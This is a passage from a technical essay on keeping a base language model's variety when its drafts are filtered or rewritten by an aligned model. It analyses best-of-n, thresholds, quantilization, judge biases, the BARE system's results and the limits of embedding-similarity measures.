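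The formula also implies that filtering can make an idea at most 1/Z times as common as it was in the drafts, because a(y) is never more than 1. Raising an idea from 0.1% of drafts to 10% of the output therefore requires rejecting at least 99% of drafts.

Filtering multiplies the ratio of two ideas' frequencies by the ratio of their acceptance rates, a(A)/a(B), so their relative frequency stays the same only if the filter accepts both at the same rate. Small differences in acceptance compound if a developer trains a model on the filtered texts, uses it to write the next drafts and filters again. If the filter accepts familiar ideas 1.5 times as often as unusual ones, and each new model matches its training texts exactly, the ratio of familiar to unusual ideas grows by a factor of 1.5^5, or about 7.6, over five rounds.

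### How many drafts an unusual idea takes

A 95% chance of finding an idea that appears in 1% of drafts takes about 300 draws, as calculated earlier, but only if every draft containing the idea is usable. If only a fifth of those drafts are coherent, the usable share falls to 0.2% and the number of draws rises to about 1,500. If the filter also wrongly rejects half of the coherent ones, the number rises to about 3,000. The number of draws needed is roughly 3/(q × c × s), where q is the share of drafts with the idea, c is the share of those that are coherent and s is the share of the coherent ones that the filter keeps.

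Finding one idea once takes 1,500 drafts, and the judge has to read all of them. That is 150,000 tokens for 100-token answers and 4.5 million tokens for 3,000-token stories.

A rare idea also has to reach the reader. Suppose a fifth of all drafts are coherent, 1% of the coherent drafts contain the idea, and the filter keeps 90% of the coherent drafts and 5% of the others. It then accepts 22% of drafts, and 82% of those are coherent. From 1,500 drafts, it accepts about 330, and two or three of them contain the idea. Someone who reads ten accepted texts chosen at random has an 8% chance of seeing it, compared with 2% for ten raw drafts. To get the full benefit of the filter, the system must also group the accepted texts by idea and show one from each group.

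Some evidence suggests that a few hundred drafts are enough to cover broad categories. In *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025), the Llama 3.1 70B base model and its aligned version each wrote 500 posts for a collection of 20 internet discussion groups, choosing the groups themselves. The base model's posts covered 19 of the 20 groups and the aligned model's covered 14, even though the aligned model ran at a higher temperature (1.0 against 0.7). A group missing after 500 posts probably makes up less than 0.6% of the model's output. But a discussion group is a much broader category than an idea, and the count included posts of any quality.

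So the premise that a practical number of drafts captures the base model's variety holds for ideas that appear in several percent of drafts. For ideas that appear in less than about 1%, it depends heavily on the share of drafts that are coherent, which varies a lot with the prompt.

### A filter on GPT-3's output

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) built an early system of this kind to produce a large collection of everyday cause-and-effect knowledge, such as the fact that someone who starts running will get in shape. People had already written about 600,000 such entries, at an estimated cost of $40,000.

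The drafts came from GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, first wrote 165,000 events, such as "X starts running". Each prompt included ten examples drawn at random from a set of 100. A smaller and cheaper version then wrote ten continuations for each event under each of seven headings, such as what X needed beforehand or how X feels afterwards. This produced nearly 12 million drafts. West and colleagues removed duplicates and fragments, which left 6.46 million. They estimated the cost at $6,000.

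The filter was a separate classifier, called the critic, trained on human judgments of whether an entry was correct. The filtered output is the model's probability multiplied by the critic's verdict (1 for correct, 0 otherwise), which is the formula above with a fixed rule. A stricter critic left fewer entries, but a small model trained on them produced better knowledge than one trained on the larger, unfiltered set.

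Many of GPT-3's drafts were similar to one another. Using a measure of word overlap, West and colleagues counted 4.38 million sufficiently different entries among the 6.46 million, or 68%, compared with about 93% of the human collection. The problem was worst under the heading for how X feels, where GPT-3 used only about 2,000 different phrases in over a million entries, while people used 12,000 in 62,000 entries. Part of the gap comes from length, since GPT-3's phrases averaged under two words and the human phrases averaged four. Still, filtering could not add feelings that GPT-3 never mentioned.

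Stricter filtering also helps less in some uses than in others. *CAR* (2023), a project on answering commonsense questions, trained models on the same GPT-3 entries, both unfiltered and filtered at four critic cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.9. Even the strict cutoffs brought only marginal gains, and the project ended up using the unfiltered entries for one of its two model types.

The critic in this system judged only whether a statement was true of everyday life. An unusual statement can be true, so there is no obvious reason for such a critic to reject it. A judge that rates stories or travel advice has to decide what counts as good, which leaves more room for a bias toward the familiar.

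### Three ways to set the bar

The simplest filter keeps every draft that scores above a fixed threshold. Best-of-n selection draws n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Quantilization ranks drafts by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q, such as the top 10%.

The next table applies these rules to the trip example from the previous section, where the scoring model gave Yellowstone and Acadia 1 each, Marfa 0.5 and junk −1. The last row repeats the result of preference training for comparison.

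| Rule | Yellowstone | Acadia | Marfa | Junk | Drafts per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 1 |
| Score of at least 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 2.5 |
| Score of at least 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Best of 4 | 50.7% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 4 |
| Best of 10 | 64.8% | 32.4% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 10 |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
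| Preference training, β = 0.25 | 63.7% | 31.9% | 4.3% | 0.06% | 1 |

Best-of-10 selection gives nearly the same output as preference training, though Marfa appears slightly less often. A user who ran the base model ten times for every answer would use ten times the compute and still get the aligned model's range of answers.

A filter that accepts each draft with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the draft's score and r_max the highest possible score, gives exactly the same distribution as the preference-training formula. In the example with β = 0.25, this filter would keep every Yellowstone and Acadia draft, 13.5% of the Marfa drafts and about one junk draft in 3,000. Filtering with the same scores and strictness that the developer used in training therefore reproduces the aligned model's distribution.

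Best-of-n fits the same formula. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the probability of outputting a given draft is F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that a base draft scores no higher than this one and G is the chance that it scores lower. This is because the winner scores no higher than a given level only if all n drafts do. When each single draft is improbable, the output probability is close to n F^(n−1) times the draft's original probability, so best-of-n acts approximately like a filter that accepts a draft with probability F^(n−1) and keeps one draft in n overall.

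Under best-of-10 selection, a draft at the 95th percentile of scores becomes about 6.3 times as common, one at the 80th becomes 1.3 times as common, and one at the median falls to a fiftieth of its original frequency. The break-even point is about the 77th percentile, so unusual ideas become rarer unless the judge scores them in roughly the top quarter of all drafts.

Beirami and colleagues also studied how far best-of-n moves the output from the base distribution, as measured by KL divergence. They proved that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier work had often treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. For n = 10 the bound is 1.40, while the true divergence in the trip example is 1.08. A threshold that keeps one draft in ten always has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. Best-of-10 needs the same number of drafts but moves the output less, because it returns a mediocre draft when a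 batch has nothing better.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee varied outputs, though. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-10 then returns the higher-scoring answer 99.9% of the time, yet the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however many drafts are sampled. Selection has nearly eliminated one of the two answers here, even though researchers often read a low divergence as a sign that training or selection has preserved the base model's abilities.

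The same paper shows that the winner of n drafts beats a fresh base draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time. If no scores tie, the fresh draft is as likely as any other to be the best of the n + 1, so it wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Going from 10 drafts to 100 raises the maximum win rate only from 91% to 99%, but the frequency of an idea at the 90th percentile falls from 3.9 times its original level to about 0.003 times, so large values of n are a poor choice for someone who wants variety.

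Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization for software agents whose goals leave out something that people care about. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action may choose one that scores well for a terrible reason. Picking at random among the top 10% of the actions a person might take makes that less likely. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, the expected harm from this rule is at most 10 times that of drawing from the full distribution of actions a person might take, whatever the harm is.

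By the filter formula, a quantilizer that keeps a fraction q of drafts makes no draft more than 1/q times as likely. If a harmful draft y does damage c(y), the expected damage therefore grows by at most a factor of 1/q. If one draft in 10,000 is dangerous, at most one in 1,000 picks from the top 10% will be, even if the scoring model gives dangerous texts high scores. The same argument limits the factor to 1/Z for a threshold and n for best-of-n. Taylor also showed that quantilization gets the highest expected score of any rule with this guarantee.

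These are worst-case limits, and a competent filter will reduce harm. But they show that the two aims of a combined system conflict when the judge is poor, because a stricter filter can make both rare good ideas and rare bad ones more common. The guarantee also depends on a safe starting distribution, which a model of web text may not provide. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated use. If the damage comes from a combination of texts, the limit for two separate picks is 1/q², or a factor of 100 for the top 10%.

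Selection rules affect breadth mainly through how they treat drafts that are all good enough. A threshold keeps these drafts in their original proportions. Best-of-n and preference training favor higher-scoring drafts even when no reader would notice the difference. Keeping a top fraction preserves the proportions among the drafts it selects, but its cutoff varies with the prompt. If only 5% of the drafts are coherent, half of the top 10% is incoherent, and if 90% are good, keeping the top 10% discards most of the good ones. A threshold set low enough to exclude only bad drafts is the best of the three for breadth, provided the judge can tell an odd draft from a bad one.

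### Judges' taste for model-like text

Zhu and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4o one model-written entry alongside three real ones and asked it to pick the one of lowest quality. A judge guessing at random would pick a real entry 75% of the time, but on some of the datasets GPT-4o picked one well over 75% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it mistook less common real entries for poor synthetic ones. They did not test this, and some of the real emails and posts may have been bad.

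Laurito and colleagues (2025) compared the choices of language models and people in a larger experiment, and Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed their data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The experiment used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with one description by a person and one by each of five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The same five models then chose between the human and the model-written description, in both orders. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

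A base model's drafts resemble people's writing more than an aligned model's do, so this preference could matter a great deal in a filter. Suppose a system compares a draft that reads like a person's with one that reads like a chatbot's. If the product results carried over, the judge would keep the first draft 5% to 23% of the time, while people would keep it 64% of the time. This is an extrapolation, because Laurito and colleagues compared texts by people with texts by aligned models and did not test base-model drafts.

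Żatuchin then tested whether the models favored their own text. They chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal and the judge's general leaning would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The design would very probably have detected a gap of five points. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin declares an interest because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

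Other studies do find that judges favor themselves or close relatives. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, compared each judge's verdicts with human labels and with the verdicts of six unrelated judges. In most pairings with a related model, the judge favored that model more than people did. Earlier studies often compared a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for others', which confuses bias with quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separated the two by subtracting reference judgments of quality. Żatuchin's review reports that the remaining bias fell by a third to a half when the researchers rewrote both answers in the same style.

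In a filtering system, though, every draft comes from the same base model, so a judge's preference for a particular source cannot affect which drafts it keeps. The judge could still favor drafts that happen to resemble an aligned model's writing, so the findings about style and predictability are more relevant here than those about source preference.

### Predictable drafts and equally good ones

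Judges may favor text that they find easy to predict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured how probable each answer was under the judge itself. Answers from models in the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, and answers from other families −1.38, so a typical token was about twice as probable in the first group. Accounting for predictability reduced the judges' measured bias toward their own family by 61%. The paper cautions that some third factor could make an answer both more predictable and better.

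The correlation between predictability and preference is modest. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in log perplexity (how unpredictable a text is) and the preference of judges comparing an English answer with a Chinese one. Squaring it suggests that predictability accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favored their own answers among the most predictable texts. The ratio measuring this bias, which would be 1 without bias, was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on medical questions.

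An experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant effect of familiarity. Judges rated selections that they or other models had made, so writing style could not reveal which model had made each one. A judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, but its preference for them was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judge. Judges seem to favor predictable text in some settings, but this tendency is not strong enough to explain most of what they do.

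Even a weak preference can reduce breadth if the judge applies it to ideas of equal quality. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested judges on this kind of case, using 50 open-ended requests from real users and 15 sampled answers to each. Twenty-five people rated every answer from 1 to 5. The paper compared their average ratings with the ratings of four language-model judges, the scores of six reward models (scoring models that developers use in preference training) and the perplexity that 56 language models gave each answer. All three measures agreed less with the human ratings when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. The paper concludes that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally well.

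Part of that drop is a statistical effect. Removing the best and worst answers leaves human ratings that lie close together, so a judge that is just as accurate will have a lower correlation with them. Average ratings also become less reliable where people disagree. The result is still a problem for a best-of-n system, which has to choose among the top few drafts, where the judge's ranking is least informative. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes three central results of the same study, but those concern how similar models' answers are and whether prompting can vary them.

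The best evidence that a judge can recognize originality comes from *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which language models scored creative and uncreative examples from three areas on detailed lists of criteria.

| Material | Creative examples | Uncreative examples | Mean score, creative | Mean score, uncreative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots | Written by people | Written by language models | 2.69 | 2.02 |
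| Uses of everyday objects to solve a problem | Unconventional solutions | Conventional solutions | 3.02 | 2.60 |
| Research papers | Accepted by a conference | Rejected, with similar ratings for soundness and presentation | 2.84 | 2.85 |

If the scores follow bell curves, a random human plot would outscore a random model-written plot about 76% of the time, and an unconventional solution would beat a conventional one about 62% of the time. So the judges did not reject unusual work in two of the three areas, and they favored human plots, whereas the product experiment found a preference for model-written text. The product experiment asked for a single choice, while Lu and colleagues asked for separate ratings of originality, logic and development. They also report only the best of several judging setups, so a less carefully designed judge would probably do worse.

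The same judges were inconsistent between runs, with three ratings of the same item agreeing only 40% of the time. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, language-model judges' rankings typically correlated with those of human panels at 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often changed the order of the models. The researchers advise against using such judges to select or rank models, or to replace expert review.

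A judge that makes random errors narrows the range of ideas less than one with a steady bias. Suppose 20% of drafts are good and a judge gets each draft wrong 30% of the time, at random. It keeps 70% of the good drafts and 30% of the bad ones, so only 37% of its output is good, but the different kinds of good ideas keep their original proportions. A judge that reliably marks down odd ideas produces cleaner output and would look better on quality scores alone, but its output covers a narrower range.

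To check for this bias directly, researchers can have people mark a sample of base drafts as acceptable or not, sort the acceptable ones by how common their idea is, and compare the filter's acceptance rates for common and rare ideas. With 200 acceptable drafts in each group, acceptance rates of 80% and 60% would be easy to tell apart.

A system can also avoid most of the problem by grouping the drafts by idea before judging them. The judge then picks the best draft in each group, and the system discards a group only if its best draft is incoherent or unsafe. Because the judge compares Marfa drafts with each other and never with Yellowstone drafts, its bias toward familiar ideas has little effect. Its bias toward a familiar style still affects which drafts it picks. The output also no longer reflects how often the base model produced each idea, which is a problem for simulating survey answers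 but not for finding ideas. A group with a single bad draft is harder to handle, because the idea may be worth keeping even if the draft is too poorly written to use.

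## Rewriting a base model's drafts with an aligned model

A filter discards a good idea if every draft containing it is badly written. If the aligned model edits drafts instead of rejecting them, the system can keep the idea and fix the writing. But the aligned model then edits everything the system outputs, so its bias toward the familiar can alter good drafts as well as bad ones.

### From three examples to a thousand problems

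Zhu and colleagues built a system of this kind, Base-Refine (BARE), which uses very few examples to make training data for other models. It works in three steps.

1. A person supplies three real examples. For school mathematics these are word problems with worked solutions, including one about a hot-dog-eating record.
2. The base model gets a short description of the task, the three examples and a marker that opens a new example, and it writes a fourth. The program repeats this 1,000 times from the same starting text, at temperature 0.7, so no draft influences another.
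3. The aligned model gets each draft separately, with instructions to match the style of the examples, remove ambiguity and correct errors without changing the theme. It returns one rewrite per draft, and the system keeps them all.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a question and solution drafted by the Llama 3.1 70B base model. The question is how many buses a school needs to rent to take 45 first-grade students on a field trip if each bus holds at most 23. The drafted solution divides 45 by 23, gets 1, puts the other 22 students in the school's van and gives the answer 1, although the question never mentions a van. The aligned version of the same model added to the question that the school has no van or other vehicle, and changed the answer to 2.

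A filter that checked the answer would have discarded the whole draft, including the field trip. The rewrite kept the setting and the numbers and ruled out the van, the one unexpected thing in the text. That is the right correction for a mathematics exercise. In a draft of a short story, the van might have been the best part, and a model told to correct errors could still have removed it.

### Where a rewriter sends the unusual drafts

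Filtering multiplies each draft's probability by an acceptance rate and rescales the results. Rewriting moves probability from one text to another. If T(z | y) is the chance that the aligned model turns draft y into text z, the output follows

p_out(z) = Σ p_base(y) T(z | y),

where the sum runs over all drafts y. Such a system can produce texts that the base model would never write, and every draft yields a finished text. The formula also works for ideas, with T(j | i) as the share of drafts with idea i that come out with idea j. If every draft keeps its idea, the output has exactly the base model's mix of ideas. If the aligned model ignores the drafts, the output is what the aligned model would have written alone.

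Suppose the drafts recommend four trips equally often: Yellowstone, the Grand Canyon, Marfa and Duluth. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is in bits, and four equally likely ideas have an entropy of 2 bits. Now suppose the aligned model keeps the two famous parks but turns half of the Marfa and Duluth drafts into recommendations for one park or the other. Each park rises to 37.5%, and Marfa and Duluth fall to 12.5% each. The entropy is then

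2 × 0.375 × log₂(1/0.375) + 2 × 0.125 × log₂(1/0.125) = 1.06 + 0.75 = 1.81 bits.

The score drops by less than a tenth, but the unusual trips lose half their drafts. If a developer trained a new drafting model on this output and repeated the process, Marfa's share would fall from 25% to about 3% in three rounds.

A filter that discarded the same half of the Marfa and Duluth drafts would reduce variety less. Each park would make up one third of the remaining drafts, and Marfa and Duluth one sixth each, for an entropy of 1.92 bits. Rewriting reduces variety more because it turns those drafts into extra copies of the common ideas instead of removing them.

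### Similarity before and after the rewrite

The table shows the mean cosine similarity that Zhu and colleagues measured with an OpenAI embedding model for four kinds of text. Lower numbers mean more variety. The math problems imitate GSM8K, a standard collection of school exercises. In the code task, the model reads a description of what a program should do and predicts its output for a given input. All the drafts come from the 70B Llama base model, and the first column shows its aligned version working alone.

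| Task | Aligned model alone | Base drafts | After rewriting by aligned Llama | After rewriting by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.421 | 0.313 | 0.305 | 0.302 |
| Code-output prediction | 0.389 | 0.477 | 0.481 | 0.471 |
| Emails (spam or legitimate) | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.406 | 0.356 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.246 | 0.162 | 0.134 | 0.285 |

The base drafts were more varied than the aligned model's texts on every task except code, even though they were sampled at a lower temperature. Zhu and colleagues found that on code the base model was repeating phrases from the three examples. (Their main comparison prints 0.468 for the base model on this task, but their appendix attributes that figure to the 8B version.) A base model given only three examples can copy them, and a rewriter that keeps the draft's theme will keep a copied theme too.

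Zhu and colleagues conclude that rewriting leaves the distribution of similarities essentially unchanged, and in their charts for mathematics and code, the averages moved by less than 0.012. But in their appendix, rewriting by the aligned Llama model closed 56% of the gap in similarity between the base model's draft emails and the aligned model's own. GPT-4o's rewrites of the newsgroup posts were also more alike than anything the aligned Llama model wrote by itself. That newsgroup result could be an error, because GPT-4o's rewrites of the smaller 8B model's posts had the lowest similarity score of all, 0.131. Even without it, the email result shows that whether rewriting preserves variety depends on the task and the rewriting model.

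The indistinguishability rate measures quality by how often GPT-4o failed to pick out the model-written entry in the previous section's judging test. Rewriting with the aligned 70B Llama raised this rate on all six of the paper's tasks, including from 44% to 54% in mathematics and from 31% to 72% in questions about medical abstracts. However, copying can also raise the rate, because it makes entries resemble real examples. On the code task, the base model scored 57% by borrowing phrases, against 49% for the aligned model. A high rate can also mean that the entries are more typical than the real ones, so it doesn't show whether rewriting kept what was unusual in the drafts.

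### Which model improved the training data

The more practical test is to train a model on the generated problems. Zhu and colleagues took Llama 3.2 1B, a small aligned model that solved 21.8% of 500 school math test problems, and trained copies of it on different sets of 1,000 generated problems. Accuracy rose to 22.4% with unedited base drafts but fell to 17.8% with problems from the aligned Llama model alone. With BARE's problems, it reached 29.8% when the aligned Llama model rewrote the drafts and 35.8% when GPT-4o did. Training on 1,000 of the real problems gave 26.6%.

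The abstract reports a 101% improvement, from 17.8% to 35.8%. The two systems compared differ in the drafter, the use of GPT-4o and the addition of a second step. Zhu and colleagues also ran a fairer test in which the aligned Llama model wrote the drafts and everything else stayed the same.

| Drafter | Aligned Llama as refiner | GPT-4o as refiner |
|---|---|---|
| Base Llama | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| Aligned Llama | 25.4% | 30.8% |

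Replacing the aligned drafter with the base one added 4.4 points with the Llama refiner and 5.0 with GPT-4o. Replacing the Llama refiner with GPT-4o added 6.0 points to the base drafts and 5.4 to the aligned ones, so the choice of refiner mattered at least as much as the choice of drafter. When GPT-4o refined both sets of drafts, the base drafter's relative advantage was 16%, far below 101%.

With 500 test problems, an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or about 2 points. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so it must exceed 5.7 points to be significant at the 95% level. Only one of the four gaps does, and narrowly. Averaging the two gaps for each choice of drafter or refiner gives a more precise estimate. The base drafter's average advantage is 4.7 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 8.7, and GPT-4o's average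 advantage as refiner is 5.7 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 9.7. Both effects are probably real, but these intervals are too wide to tell which is larger.

All the models answered the same 500 problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison might narrow these intervals. However, the intervals don't account for the chance variation from drawing one set of 1,000 problems and training on it once. That variation may be large. The paper reports the aligned Llama model's score alone as 17.8% in its main results and 22.4% in the table for the drafter experiment. The second number may be a misprint, since 22.4% is also the base model's score. If it instead comes from a second run, repeating the same procedure moved the score by 4.6 points, as much as changing the drafter did.

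Other numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. The text reports 32.8% in mathematics for BARE with the 70B Llama models, but the charts and appendix give 29.8%. The 32.8% result belongs to 8B drafts rewritten by GPT-4o. For the medical questions, one chart shows 79% for 8B drafts rewritten by GPT-4o, while the appendix gives 72%.

On several tasks, another method beat BARE. With the 70B Llama models, training on the aligned model's data alone was slightly better for code prediction (26.0% against 25.6%) and for questions about Wikipedia articles (55% against 54%). On spam detection, BARE's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed spam) was 0.771, below both the aligned model's 0.848 and the unedited drafts' 0.819. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the refiner, since GPT-4o as refiner gave better results on all three tasks. But on the medical questions, GPT-4o's rewrites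 of the 70B drafts gave 63%, against 73% for the unedited drafts.

The Wikipedia and medical tests had only 100 questions each, so even these gaps could be chance. On the Wikipedia questions, BARE got 58 right and an established method got 49, a gain the abstract reports as 18.4%. With 100 questions, two accuracies near 50% have to differ by about 14 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

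BARE's clearest gain was in classifying newsgroup posts. On 500 test items, a classifier trained on BARE's posts from the 70B models reached 49% accuracy, compared with 29% for the unedited drafts and 30% for the aligned model's posts. With the 8B models, the rewritten posts did no better than the drafts (40% against 41%). The advantage also seems to depend on having few examples, since in mathematics the aligned model caught up once it had about 100.

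### A second test, at Ericsson

Engineers at the telecommunications company Ericsson adapted the method to write questions and answers about repairing mobile networks. In *Think Less, Label Better*, Shi, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) used a 14B Qwen3 base model to write the drafts and an 8B aligned Qwen3 model to rewrite them using relevant technical documents. A filter then kept only the pairs that the documents supported. The researchers repeated the test on questions drawn from mobile-network standards.

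| | Base model only | Aligned model only | Base drafts with aligned rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs: mean similarity of questions | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Repairs: pairs that passed the filter | 3.4% | 76.9% | 33.6% |
| Standards: mean similarity of questions | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Standards: pairs that passed the filter | 21.5% | 26.8% | 49.2% |

The second row shows why someone might prefer rewriting to filtering alone. To get 300 usable pairs about repairs, the base model alone would need to write about 8,900 drafts. If the aligned model rewrites the drafts, about 890 drafts and as many rewrites are enough. The aligned model alone needs about 390 attempts.

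By this measure, the combined system kept all of the base model's variety on the standards, but on the repairs, similarity rose 40% of the way from the base model's level to the aligned model's. Rewriting may not be the only cause of these results, because the filter also shaped the final set. The comparison between the base and aligned models is also imperfect, because the base model was nearly twice as large. Shi and colleagues did not train a model on the results, so their test supports BARE's claim about variety but doesn't show whether the variety was useful.

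### What editing does to a collection of texts

Most research on AI editing starts from texts that people wrote, which makes it a reasonable guide to rewriting a base model's drafts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to three aligned models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only the grammar.

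Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to compare students' revisions of their essays with edits made by models. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' edits moved them further, in nearly the same direction whichever model did the editing, and into a region that contained no essays by people. The shifts were large even when the models were told to make minimal edits. The paper also reports that the edited essays were less diverse and that the models often removed colloquialisms, anecdotes and examples.

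In one essay, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the advantages, but still concluded that America is not ready. An instruction to keep the theme, like BARE's, would not have prevented this, since the theme did not change.

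Other studies find that editing narrows style in particular. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that texts by different people became more uniform in linguistic complexity after a language model polished them. This happened with every prompt tested, including those that asked only for clarity or readability. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting research abstracts with a language model weakened the traces of the writers' native languages. The paper calls this result an upper bound because a single model rewrote every abstract, whereas real authors use different tools or none. Systems like BARE also use a single model for all rewriting, so the upper bound is the normal case for them.

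AI editing can change texts in a consistent way without making them converge, however. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared documents before and after AI editing and found a sharp drop in the proportion of content words. The average drop was 3.1 times the standard deviation of the drops, so almost every document must have changed in the same direction. But word variety barely rose, and the edited texts did not resemble texts that AI systems write from scratch, which use more varied words.

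The best evidence for rewriting comes from the 2025 paper *Generative Data Refinement*, which describes a system that rewrites existing texts, in this case to remove toxic language. In a sample of 10,000 texts, the rewritten versions were slightly more varied than the originals, by both word overlap and embedding distance, and much more varied than conversations a model had written from scratch. This is probably close to the best case for rewriting, because removing insults leaves most of a text unchanged, while a base model's draft may need a new solution or a new ending.

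*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) studied the reverse order, in which people edit an aligned model's drafts. Their edits made the drafts more varied, but not as varied as text they wrote unaided. In BARE's drafter experiment, rewriting by an aligned model added no variety to the aligned drafter's mathematics problems, which had a mean similarity of 0.421 before rewriting and 0.421 or 0.422 afterwards. An editor seldom adds much variety to uniform drafts, so the variety in the final texts must come mostly from the drafts.

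A study of programming suggests that style converges more than ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 Kaggle contests between 2019 and 2026. He compared the programs within each contest by the text of their code and by an embedding meant to capture their approach to the problem. In a check on 25 artificial programs, the embedding grouped them by method and the text measure grouped them by naming style. After ChatGPT's release, the text of the programs became more alike, but he found no significant change in how similar their approaches were.

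Burtch thinks people may choose the method themselves when they ask an AI assistant for code and leave the rest to the assistant, so only the rest converges. But his evidence that approaches stayed stable is weaker than his evidence about text. The 95% interval for the monthly change in approach runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, which includes the −0.0017 he found for text. Contests with more AI-written comments also had somewhat more similar approaches, an effect about half as large as the one for text.

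If he is right, a refiner will probably preserve what its prompt tells it to preserve and standardize everything else. BARE's prompt protects only the theme, so a longer list of things to keep might protect more. The essay experiment suggests a longer list will help only to a limited extent, because the models changed meaning even when told to fix only grammar.

### What a similarity score can miss

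Most of these results about variety, including BARE's, depend on embedding similarity, which can rise and make drafts look less varied even when no ideas have been lost. Suppose two drafts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If editing gives both the same polished tone and this adds (1, 1) to each vector, they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8. The difference between the vectors is unchanged, and a reader would still find two separate ideas.

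Mean cosine similarity can also fail to reflect a loss of diversity. *ANDES* (2026), a system for generating training data, checks for batches in which superficially different scenarios share one reasoning template. A problem about students and buses and one about eggs and cartons may both require dividing and rounding up, but an embedding model may well place them far apart because their vocabularies differ. A refiner that turned every awkward mathematics problem into one of a few standard types could therefore leave the mean cosine similarity almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues noticed this limitation when they discounted a low similarity score for one of the prompting methods they tested, because its problems differed mostly in flavor text.

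Length can also change the score. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The content and the authors stayed the same, but the mean cosine rose with length from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences, and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE, which was. Under a third model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Rewriting often changes a text's length, and in the school-bus problem it lengthened both the question and the solution.

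Liu and Shu did not test the OpenAI embedding model that Zhu and colleagues used, but in their review of 31 studies they rated none of the one-time comparisons that used commercial embedding models as at risk. So length probably doesn't explain the gap of 0.108 between base and aligned mathematics problems. Length is harder to rule out in the comparison of drafts with their rewrites, because the change there was only 0.008, and even mpnet's scores shifted by up to 0.026 when only length changed.

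In the trip example, a real loss of variety changes the mean cosine only slightly. If two drafts with the same idea have a cosine of 0.8 and two with different ideas have a cosine of 0.4, the mean for four equally common trips is 0.50. After the aligned model turns half of the Marfa and Duluth drafts into park recommendations, the mean is 0.525. An unchanged cosine is good evidence that rewriting did not collapse the drafts into a few ideas, but it can't rule out a loss of this size.

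One easy safeguard is to compare only texts of similar length. Another is the placebo test that Liu and Shu recommend, which replaces each text with a random one of the same length and recalculates the score. Any difference that remains after the replacement comes from length, not content. In their Reddit data, the placebo reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal forums.

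A more direct check is to estimate T(j | i). People label the main idea of each draft and each rewrite without knowing which ones are paired, then count how many unusual ideas survive. With 100 drafts of unusual ideas, the standard error of the survival rate is at most 5 percentage points, so a rewriter that keeps half of them is easy to distinguish from one that keeps 90%. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues reports such a count.

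## Switching between the two models while a text is being written

Filters and rewriters start from a finished draft, while token-level mixing brings in the aligned model as the text is being written. The system can therefore use a single unusual word from the base model even if the rest of that model's answer would have been incoherent. This only works if each model can continue a sentence that the other began.

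### How often the two models agree

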